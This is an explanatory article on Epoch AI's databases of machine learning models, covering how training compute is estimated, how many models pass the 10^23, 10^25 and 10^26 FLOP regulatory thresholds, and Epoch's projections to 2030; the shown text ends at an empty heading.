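# Epoch AI's databases of notable AI models and models above regulatory compute thresholds

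## What Epoch AI's model databases contain

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that publishes a free database of machine learning models, from learning machines of the 1950s to current chatbots. Its staff record who built each model, when it was built, and how much computation was used to train it, if they can find or estimate that figure. Laws and bills on AI use training computation as a criterion for which models to regulate, with thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the database also serves as a public count of the models above each threshold.

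A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers. Computers usually use this format to hold numbers with a fractional part. The same source also uses the petaFLOP, which is a quadrillion (10^15) FLOP. Training compute is a total, whereas the FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that chip makers advertise is a speed.

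Training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 470 petaFLOP of compute, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey that draws on Epoch's data. Training OpenAI's later GPT-4o took an estimated 38 billion petaFLOP (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), roughly 80 million times as much. Both figures exclude trial runs before the final one.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts a multiplication fused with an addition as two FLOP, and counts operations on low-precision and high-precision numbers equally. A model's compute figure also includes the compute used to train any earlier model it incorporates.

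### From a 2022 paper to a public database

Epoch AI's data began with a group of volunteers who started collecting information on machine learning models in 2021. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used this data in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to measure how fast training compute was growing. Their dataset had 123 "milestone" systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's 2018 analysis of the same question. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also warned that the dataset was biased in several ways and probably contained mistakes.

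The paper's success led the group to found Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The organisation is funded mostly by donations. The largest grant listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. Epoch also has contracts with companies whose models it tracks, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has advised the EU AI Office. It does not lobby or recommend policies, but it does describe what a policy would do, such as how many developers a compute threshold would cover.

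By early 2024, a US executive order and the EU AI Act had both based reporting requirements on training compute. In response, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) published *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which lists models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Training at that scale then cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. They found 81 such models and another 86 that might qualify but lacked confirmed training details. They called models above this threshold "large-scale". In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had used the same term for models with exceptionally high compute compared with others of the same period, so a model could be large-scale in that sense and fall well short of 10^23 FLOP.

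In June 2024 Epoch AI opened a data hub with two datasets, one of over 800 notable models and one of over 180 large-scale models. The large-scale dataset grew quickly, and in October 2024 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and 94 more that probably did. The same page gives the sum of the two, 221, as the number of large-scale models "with known compute". Treating all 221 as confirmed may overstate the count by about three quarters.

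The two datasets later became parts of a single database. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) covered more than 3,000 models, with separate downloads for the full database and for its notable, large-scale and frontier subsets. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a total of over 3,700 models after an update on November 24, 2026.

### The subsets and their sizes

Exact totals come from Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, as it stood in November 2026.

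| Group | What puts a model in it | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Meets the basic inclusion rules | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Frontier | Among the top 5 by training compute at release | 138 |
| Large-scale | Trained, or possibly trained, with at least 10^23 FLOP | 521 |
| With a training compute figure | Developer reported it or Epoch estimated it | 1,429 |

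The groups overlap, so their counts can't be added to get a total. Meta's Llama 2-70B, Epoch's worked example, is notable on four grounds and is also above 10^23 FLOP. A famous model from the 1990s can be notable with a tiny fraction of that compute, while some recent language models that exceed 10^23 FLOP are not notable. About 2,600 models are not marked notable. Epoch found many of them during other research, for example on algorithmic progress or AI for biology, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025).

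Frontier status is relative, so the compute a model needs to qualify rises as developers train bigger models. The threshold for large-scale models is fixed at 10^23 FLOP, and more models cross it every year.

The last row of the table, which matters most for policy, shows that only 38% of the models have a training compute figure. For the rest, Epoch can at best judge whether a model might have passed a threshold, so the large-scale flag covers models that "may have been" trained with 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues needed this category for systems like Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, whose developers had published too little to support an estimate. They took models from 2022 or later with unknown compute and dropped those with fewer than 3 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns) or fewer than 10 billion training data points. They also dropped models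 fine-tuned from others, then reviewed the rest by hand.

Most other fields have gaps as well. Epoch has a parameter count for 64% of models, the type of training hardware for 32%, the training time for 15% and an estimated training cost for 6%. It gives 95% of entries a confidence label, which shows how far off the numbers may be. Where staff worked out a figure themselves, they often recorded their reasoning in a notes field. The notes for Llama 2-70B give two estimates of its training compute, 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the model's size and training data. About 45% of models have such notes, which let readers check the calculations.

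### What gets a model in

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three minimum conditions for a model to enter the database. Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and matters to machine learning. The model must learn, which rules out hand-written algorithms, and someone must actually have trained it.

To count as notable, a model must then satisfy at least one of six criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
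- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- historical significance on a par with the criteria above;
- comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch's staff.

The cost threshold rises with the record once the record exceeds $100 million, because one percent of it is then more than $1 million. By September 2025, Epoch estimated that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the record were $300 million, a model would need to cost $3 million. A model that costs $1.5 million would have qualified a few years ago but would fail now unless it met another criterion. The wording leaves unclear whether a model that once qualified keeps its status when the threshold rises.

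To judge whether a model was state of the art, Epoch asks whether it was the best in existence at a task of genuine interest, and normally looks for a result on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). A benchmark is recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue with the benchmark as a key result. Staff can accept other evidence, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model whose developers compared it with rival forecasters on a weather database that was not a standalone benchmark.

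The last two criteria, historical significance and staff discretion, leave the most room for judgment. Many early neural networks qualify as historically significant because they influenced later work, even though they performed worse than rival methods. Staff can use their discretion to include, for example, a model that offers the best performance for its cost on an important task but doesn't hold the top score.

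Epoch applies the rules to a few examples. It includes SNARC, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator of the early 1950s, because it was one of the first neural learning systems and, although it has no paper of its own, other sources confirm that it existed. Epoch excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of machine, despite its historical importance, because the work reports no trained model. It also excludes *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a paper on how performance at board games changes with compute, because the models are small and were not meant to achieve record results, and the paper has too few citations.

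The board-games paper is excluded for lack of notability, yet the full database includes about 2,600 models that are not marked notable. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation covered only notable models until July 2025. The examples seem to date from that period, which probably explains the inconsistency. They are therefore a good guide to the notable subset but not to the full database.

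### Why the version matters

Epoch AI's descriptions of the criteria conflict. The inclusion rules of June 2026 set the citation threshold at 5,000, but the database's main page still listed 1,000 in July. Sevilla and colleagues also used 1,000 in 2022, so the higher number is probably the newer rule and the main page out of date, although the changelog doesn't record the change.

It is harder to tell which definition of a frontier model is current. In April 2025 Epoch AI defined it as a model in the top 5 by training compute at release. Epoch AI used top 10 on its main page in September 2025 and July 2026, but top 5 in its field guide of November 2026, which is also the definition given for the 138 models in the table above. To be certain which one the data follows, a user would have to download it and redo the ranking.

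These details can change published statistics. Stanford's AI Index charts the number of notable models by year, using Epoch's data. For 2018, the 2025 edition shows 51 notable models, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows 37. The counts for every year from 2016 to 2020 fell between the two editions. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch keeps adding new and historic models, but additions cannot lower a total. The rise in the citation threshold could explain the drop, since a paper with 2,000 citations would meet the old threshold but not the new one. Neither organisation confirms that this happened. Stanford HAI gives the date of its snapshot as February 12, 2026, and anyone who quotes a count from the database should also state the snapshot date, the subset and the definition used.

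### How Epoch finds models, and what it misses

Epoch runs an automated web search for new models every week, and staff add others they spot in news coverage, company announcements and academic papers. Epoch adds new entries almost daily, according to its *Database updates*.

The 2024 search for large-scale models was the most thorough use of this method. Rahman and colleagues started from leaderboards because developers routinely test their models on benchmarks, and the models with the most compute tend to score highest. On Papers With Code, a site that collected research papers and benchmark results, they checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 submitted evaluations, plus every model with at least 1 billion parameters. They searched Hugging Face, the main repository of downloadable models, for models of at least that size with more than 100 downloads. They also checked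 Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

To find models that English-language sources would have missed, the team searched in 15 other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, and read the top 100 results for three to six keywords in each. The most productive searches were in Chinese, where searching Baidu for phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models the team had never heard of. Searching scholarly databases turned up nothing that the other methods had not already found. The team then set up an automated search that covers five of the 15 languages each month, so it should find a new model in any of them within three months.

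This kind of search cannot find models that developers keep secret, and Rahman and colleagues could not say how many of those exist. It can also be unclear whether a company that advertises an AI assistant trained its own model or uses someone else's. This was the case for Salesforce's EinsteinGPT and for security products such as Darktrace.

Small models are also underrepresented because they are less likely to meet the notability criteria and less likely to have public documentation, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its work on model counts. This hardly affects counts of models above 10^25 FLOP, but a count at a low threshold will probably be too small.

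Coverage is thinner for earlier years. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. The early ones come mainly from textbooks and reviews, so they are the systems that historians of the field remembered. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and worse for specialised areas such as audio generation.

Coverage of the newest models is also incomplete at first. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days or weeks, but lesser-known ones can take months, and a compute estimate may follow later still. The AI Index's 2025 edition reported 61 notable models for 2024, and its 2026 edition raised that figure to 98. The 2026 edition reports 95 for 2025, but this apparent decline will disappear if late additions raise the 2025 figure even a tenth as much as they raised the 2024 figure.

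## How training compute is estimated and how many models pass each threshold

If a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch's staff enter that figure. Otherwise they estimate it, mainly by two methods. One calculates the number of operations from the model's size and training data, and the other works from the chips used and how long they ran. If a developer has released too little information for either, staff can infer the compute from the model's test scores. This is the least accurate method, and Epoch relied on it for several well-known models near 10^25 FLOP.

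### Counting operations and chip-hours

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

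training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass. The estimate is therefore 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters on each token, and Epoch counts only the active part. For a model that activates a tenth of its parameters, an estimate based on the full parameter count would be ten times too high.

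The hardware method multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. According to the notes that Epoch AI keeps on Llama 2-70B, Meta used 1,720,320 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of 311.84 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation:

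1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (311.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The two results differ by about 9%. They would match if utilisation had been 43.5%, which is well within the normal range.

Few developers publish as much as Meta did, so the hardware method often needs more guesswork. OpenAI said only that training ImageGPT, its 2020 image-generation model, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation and a 16-bit number format, the likely choice of format for a large company in 2020, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For Mistral Large, Epoch had a training cost but no chip-hours, so staff converted the cost into computing time at a cloud provider's prices. Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because that avoids guessing the utilisation.

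Epoch's documentation is inconsistent about whether a model's training compute includes post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot or a reasoning model. Its estimation guide puts fine-tuning compute in a separate field, but its guide to the database's fields defines the main figure as pretraining plus fine-tuning. Only 7% of models have an entry in the separate field. The inconsistency mattered little when post-training added little compute, but it matters more now that developers run reinforcement learning on a large scale.

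### Inferring compute from test scores

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size or training hardware. Stanford's AI Index lists its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch estimated from the model's benchmark scores (a method called benchmark imputation).

To estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI collected the scores of other models whose training compute was known. For each benchmark, staff fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute and read off the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. Staff fitted the curves only to models that used compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, because the models with unknown compute were probably even more efficient.

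Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known training compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The published test has only seven comparisons, and the estimate was too high in five of them. The worst estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true value was 1.0 × 10^24.

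More worrying for a threshold count, the estimates put two of the five models whose true compute was below 10^25 above that threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and a Llama 3 model at 2.0 × 10^25 when it was 6.3 × 10^24. If GPT-4o's estimate were wrong by a factor of 5, its true compute could be as low as 7.6 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, or as high as 1.9 × 10^26, which is above 10^26.

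Imputation also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. A newer model can reach a given score with less compute than the models used to fit the curve, so the curve overestimates its compute. Epoch declined to impute the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had imputed, because the true figure would "likely be lower than it appears". If methods had become three times as efficient since the curve was fitted, a model with an imputed figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would actually have used 5 × 10^25.

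Epoch doesn't impute training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without more training. Most leading models released since o1 are reasoning models, so the method applies to few new models.

Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch's staff compared their quality. Meta had reported training Movie Gen with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and the developers of both had more hardware, so Epoch judged that both models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP.

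### Confidence labels

Epoch AI defines its confidence labels as 90% intervals. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one for a Confident entry, 10 for a Likely entry and about 31 for a Speculative entry. Each label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is most uncertain, usually compute.

Staff choose a label by asking how much each assumption could change the estimate. An unknown utilisation rate between 30% and 50% changes it by less than a factor of 2, so the estimate can still be Confident. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is only Likely because its paper reports one week of training on one V100 chip but not the number format, which could change the result by a factor of 4. Epoch's example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4, because its training time and hardware come from second-hand reports.

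The list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels, which are high-precision, low-precision and speculative. These look like an older version of the same scale, but GPT-4 is low-precision on the list, one step better than its rating in the documentation. Its estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 10 in either direction gives a range of 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26, and a factor of 31 gives a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26.

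A high-precision estimate can still be too uncertain to show whether a model close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold exceeds it. Huawei's Pangu Ultra has a high-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would fall below the threshold if the true figure were 10% lower. Of the 25 models on the list that have a figure, 14 are at or below 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Counts above 10^23 and 10^25

These are the counts Epoch has published, with models it judged to be above a threshold kept apart from those that only might be.

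| Threshold | Date | Judged to be above | Might be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | April 2024 | 81 | 86 |
| 10^23 FLOP | October 2024 | 127 | 94 |
| 10^23 FLOP | May 2025 | at least 324 | no separate figure |
| 10^23 FLOP | November 2026 | 521 in both groups together | |
| 10^25 FLOP | mid-2025 | 33 | 22 |

The first two models above 10^23 FLOP were DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. Language models reached that level in 2020, and the number of new models above it each year then rose to 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, according to Rahman and colleagues. Of the 81 models they had confirmed by April 2024, 69 were language models. US organisations had built 43 and Chinese ones 19. Anyone could download 38 of the 81, though most of those were trained with less than 10^24 FLOP.

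Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models "likely" above 10^23, and the November 2026 field guide counted 521. These figures are not directly comparable with each other or with the earlier count of 81. "Likely" is a looser standard than the confirmed training details behind the 81, so the apparent fourfold rise in 14 months partly reflects a change in what Epoch counted. The 521 also includes models that are only possibly above the threshold, and it may include fine-tuned versions of the same base model, since 709 entries in the full database name another model they were built from. Only 156 of the 324 were notable, so the notable subset alone would have left out more than half of them.

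For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched most thoroughly among seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Among other developers, it looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three it had already placed at that level (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). It also checked Chinese leaderboards.

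This process identified 33 models. Epoch believes a further 22 are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule them out, either because the estimated range crosses that threshold or because there was too little information to make an estimate. The 22 include the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

Of the 33 models, nine have high-precision compute estimates, 14 have low-precision estimates, and ten are speculative. Eight of the speculative models have no compute figure, only an argument that they probably passed the threshold. One of the nine high-precision models, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training, so its figure of 5.2 × 10^25 was preliminary.

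The evidence for an estimate can be thin, as it was for Inflection-2.5. Its developer said the model was trained with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch still listed it at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that its training took at least as much compute as that of the weaker Inflection-2.

The newest entries date from around May 2025, so the number of models above 10^25 in December 2026 is almost certainly higher than the list's count.

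### Models above 10^26

Only two models on that list have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. One is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate is labeled high-precision, and even if the true figure were a third of it, Grok-3 would still be above the threshold.

The other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is much less certain. Epoch lists it at 1.5 × 10^26 but marks the figure speculative, and writes in its notes that the model "probably" used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The threshold is in the exact middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so Epoch's reasoning implies roughly even odds that Opus 4 belongs in the count.

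In a September 2026 version of a summary of its findings, Epoch AI names a third model, xAI's Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The summary may be partly out of date, because it puts the database at just over 3,200 models when the total had already passed 3,500. Still, it suggests that Epoch had no larger estimate for any model for more than a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

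Epoch does not appear to have published a newer count of models above 10^26 FLOP. Of the models it names, two, both from xAI, are fairly certain to exceed that threshold, and a third is doubtful. Readers have to filter the downloadable database to get a current count, which will omit every model without a compute estimate.

### What counts as one model

Epoch counts an expensive training run once, even when the developer turns it into many products. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is a post-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, so the two count as one model. The many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-405B do not add to the total either. Epoch based this rule on discussions of the EU AI Act, which suggested that regulators would not treat a fine-tuned version separately unless it significantly changed the risk. A law that counted every deployed version would cover more models than Epoch counts.

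The rule is harder to apply when a developer doesn't say what a model was built from. Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o and comments that they are "likely built upon a frontier model" at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the rule would count all three as one.

Newer evidence suggests that o1 came from the same pretraining run as GPT-4o. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published the pretraining loss of their past models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, and o3 is only slightly lower at 0.902, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are also separate entries on Epoch's list, share a loss of 0.279. One would expect equal loss from models that share a pretraining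 run, but it doesn't prove that they do. Counting each pair as one model, and o3 with GPT-4o as well, would reduce the total from 33 to 30.

The compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also uncertain. Anthropic's comments suggested that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch converted into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range runs from just above the 10^25 regulatory threshold to the 10^26 threshold.

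### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic released its loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), on which measurements could help AI companies pace their development. Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records for capability, were trained with under 10^26 FLOP, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, posted the same information that day and added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind Claude. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

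Kaplan attributed this to algorithmic progress, which had done more than compute to raise capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

AI companies usually keep such numbers private for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report.

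Anthropic did not give a figure for any individual model or say which ones exceeded the threshold. "Most" also seems to refer to releases, whereas Epoch counts training runs, so a year with several small models and a few very large ones could fit the statement. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes on the forum LessWrong, wrote there in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, using more than 10^26 FLOP. Several other Claude models may fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, since McCandlish expected a 10^25 threshold, which Anthropic now supports, to bring more of them under regulation.

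Anthropic also did not publish an accounting method. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figures include post-training. It is unclear whether they include other compute, such as that used to generate synthetic training data or to train a larger model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one.

Hardware-based estimates also depend on the number format used in training. On most current chips, 8-bit arithmetic runs about twice as fast as 16-bit, so the same chips perform about twice as many operations in the same time. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series initially used 3 × 10^26 operations in the 8-bit format. After the disclosure, Nesov instead guessed half as much hardware and the 16-bit format. Each change roughly halves the estimate, bringing it to about 7.5 × 10^25. Epoch makes no adjustment for format, so a wrong guess about it can move an estimate across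 a threshold.

The specific claim about 10^26 concerns models released in 2026, and all the Claude models on Epoch's list are from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't directly contradict any of Epoch's figures. Epoch put every Claude model on the list except Opus 4 at or below 5 × 10^25. The claim does make the Opus 4 estimate look high, because a model from May 2025 is less likely to have exceeded 10^26 if most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under it. However, a company can train a smaller model after a larger one.

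The implications for other companies are less clear. McCandlish said that Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, estimates for OpenAI or Google could be more accurate than those for Anthropic, though imputed estimates would still tend to be too high. Epoch does not appear to have replied publicly or revised its estimates in the first two days after the disclosure.

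## Projections of how many models will pass each threshold

In May 2025, when only one model had clearly passed 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's median projection was that 235 would do so by 2030. The figure is cumulative and counts notable models by training run, as Epoch's list does. It assumes that Epoch will be able to estimate compute for about as many new models as past trends suggest.

### From one training run to a count

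Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run in each future year. That size depends on investment (the purchase price of the training cluster's chips, servers, switches and cables), price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar buys), and how long the run lasts.

Epoch starts its price-performance projection from Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 cost between $24,000 and $48,000, including its share of servers and networking, and its peak speed is about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or twice that in 8-bit. Epoch dates the chip to July 2023, ten months after its launch, because developers need time to train and publish models on new hardware. It expects chips to become about 1.4 times as fast each year and slightly more expensive, so price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year.

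An example shows how the inputs combine. A developer with $10 billion to spend at $36,000 per chip can buy about 278,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s, utilisation is 40% and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is:

278,000 × (990 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.40 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is roughly 10^27 FLOP. The cluster that trained xAI's Grok-3 cost an estimated $4 billion, and the same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP for that amount. Epoch estimates 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, so the method gives a reasonable result for the one well-documented run above 10^26 FLOP.

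Epoch then estimates how compute is distributed across all the other models. It took the notable models of 2010 to 2024, removed the overall growth trend, and expressed each model's compute as a fraction of the largest run. A few models are close to the largest run and many use far less compute. Epoch found no clear change in the shape of this distribution over the years, so it uses the whole period. It then adjusts the upper end to match a separate forecast of how many models each year will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

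Epoch also needs the total number of notable models per year. The number with known compute has grown by 18% a year since 2010, which gives a projected 61 for 2025. The program then draws that many models at random from the distribution, counts those above the threshold and adds them to the total from earlier years.

Suppose the largest training run in some year uses 10^28 FLOP and developers release 80 notable models. A model then passes 10^26 FLOP if it uses at least 1% of the largest run's compute. If a quarter of past models reached that share, about 20 models would join the count that year. The next year, the largest run would be bigger, so a model could pass with a smaller share of that run's compute, and developers would release more models. These two effects make the projections climb steeply.

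### Three scenarios

Epoch AI ran this procedure for three scenarios, which differ in investment, the yearly number of models and the number near the largest run.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
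| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends. Training compute for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, mostly because investment roughly triples each year, and this growth slows only after 2030 as power and chips become scarce. About 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026, 30 a year later and 80 by 2028. The first models above 10^27 FLOP arrive about a year after the first above 10^26, but their total still exceeds 100 by 2030.

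The investment figures for this scenario are not quite consistent. Epoch starts from a cluster worth about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. If spending tripled every year, it would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028. To reach $200 billion in 2030, spending can grow only about 2.3-fold a year, so the slowdown must begin well before 2030.

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Companies finish the clusters they are already building, one of which would hold 400,000 Nvidia chips and cost about $17 billion, and then spending levels off. The number of notable models rises by only three or four a year instead of by a fixed percentage. This linear growth fits the data for 2010–2024 slightly better than exponential growth does. Epoch still preferred exponential growth for its median because it fits better from 2000 onwards and because the number of AI publications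 has grown exponentially. To get the lowest plausible count, Epoch combined low investment with a very small group of leading models, though it acknowledges that the two need not occur together.

The aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and that developers build data centres faster than the usual permit rules would allow. The recorded number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, which Epoch attributes mostly to delays in adding models to its database and to companies publishing less. The aggressive scenario assumes that the delays alone explain the fall, and extrapolates the 25% annual growth of 2010–2021.

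Epoch based these scenarios on staff judgment as well as data. In March 2025, 13 staff members forecast investment and the number of models near the largest training run, and Epoch chose paths that roughly follow the averages of those forecasts. In the aggressive scenario, Epoch set the share of models near the frontier at 18%, mainly to match a July 2024 forecast in which staff members' 90th percentile estimates averaged 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

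### The power check

The three scenarios specify the cost of only the largest cluster. To check whether the world could support all the projected training runs, Epoch AI added up the compute of every model projected for a given year, then calculated how many of the best available chips this would require and how much power they would draw. In the median scenario, all models together use about five times as much compute as the largest model.

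The first version failed this check. In it, the largest cluster in 2030 cost about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, and its power demand was implausibly high in both. Epoch cut the cost figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion.

Even after the cut, training would need around 50 gigawatts in 2030 in the median scenario, about half of what forecasters expect all AI data centres to draw by then. The aggressive scenario would need 700 gigawatts. That matches the highest forecast Epoch found for total demand, so training would have to take almost all of the capacity, leaving little for research or for answering users. Epoch calls this "plausible but unlikely", so the 528 models are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

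### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI tested sensitivity by moving one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and measuring the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. In the first years, the number of models near the largest run has the most effect, because only those models can reach 10^26 FLOP. By 2030 it has little effect, because the largest run in every scenario is far above 10^26 FLOP and a typical notable model is at about 10^26. In the median scenario, the number of models above the threshold grows by about 155 over 2028 and 2029, well over half of all the notable models projected for those years.

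Later in the decade, the count depends mainly on how many notable models there are and how compute is distributed among them. That distribution has varied a lot from year to year, and using 2010's instead of 2017's can change a projected count by a factor of two. Epoch's published error bands include uncertainty about the distribution, chip efficiency and the length of training runs. They exclude uncertainty about the three inputs that differ between scenarios, so the band around the median is narrower than Epoch's full uncertainty.

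Investment affects the projections less than either of these, and chip efficiency and run length affect them very little. An error in forecasting the price of chips would therefore change the projections less than an error in forecasting how many groups will train large models.

### The back-test

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3 and the large language models that followed, the average error was 8.5 models.

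Epoch takes this as some assurance that its projections to 2030 are "in the right ballpark". But the test is weaker than it looks, because it only extended the trend in training compute. It did not rebuild that trend from investment, chips and run length, so it did not test the part of the method that produces the three scenarios. An error of 5 or 8.5 is also large for numbers this small. In 2023 Epoch had compute figures for only 44 notable models of any size.

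### Why the totals are too low for older thresholds

The projection covers only notable models for which Epoch has a compute figure. It misses few models near the frontier, since a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is almost automatically notable, but it misses many that use less compute. According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. The method would have counted only 84 of them, because the rest were not notable or had no compute estimate.

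Epoch expects an undercount of this size for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run. In 2025 those thresholds were 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and by 2030 they could include 10^26. Epoch's median inputs for 2030, which include a $200 billion cluster, better chips and longer runs, imply a largest run of around 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the 10^26 threshold. If the fourfold ratio still held, the median projection of 235 notable models would correspond to roughly 900 models in all. A regulator would have to deal with all of them unless the law exempted the obscure ones.

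### A second forecast

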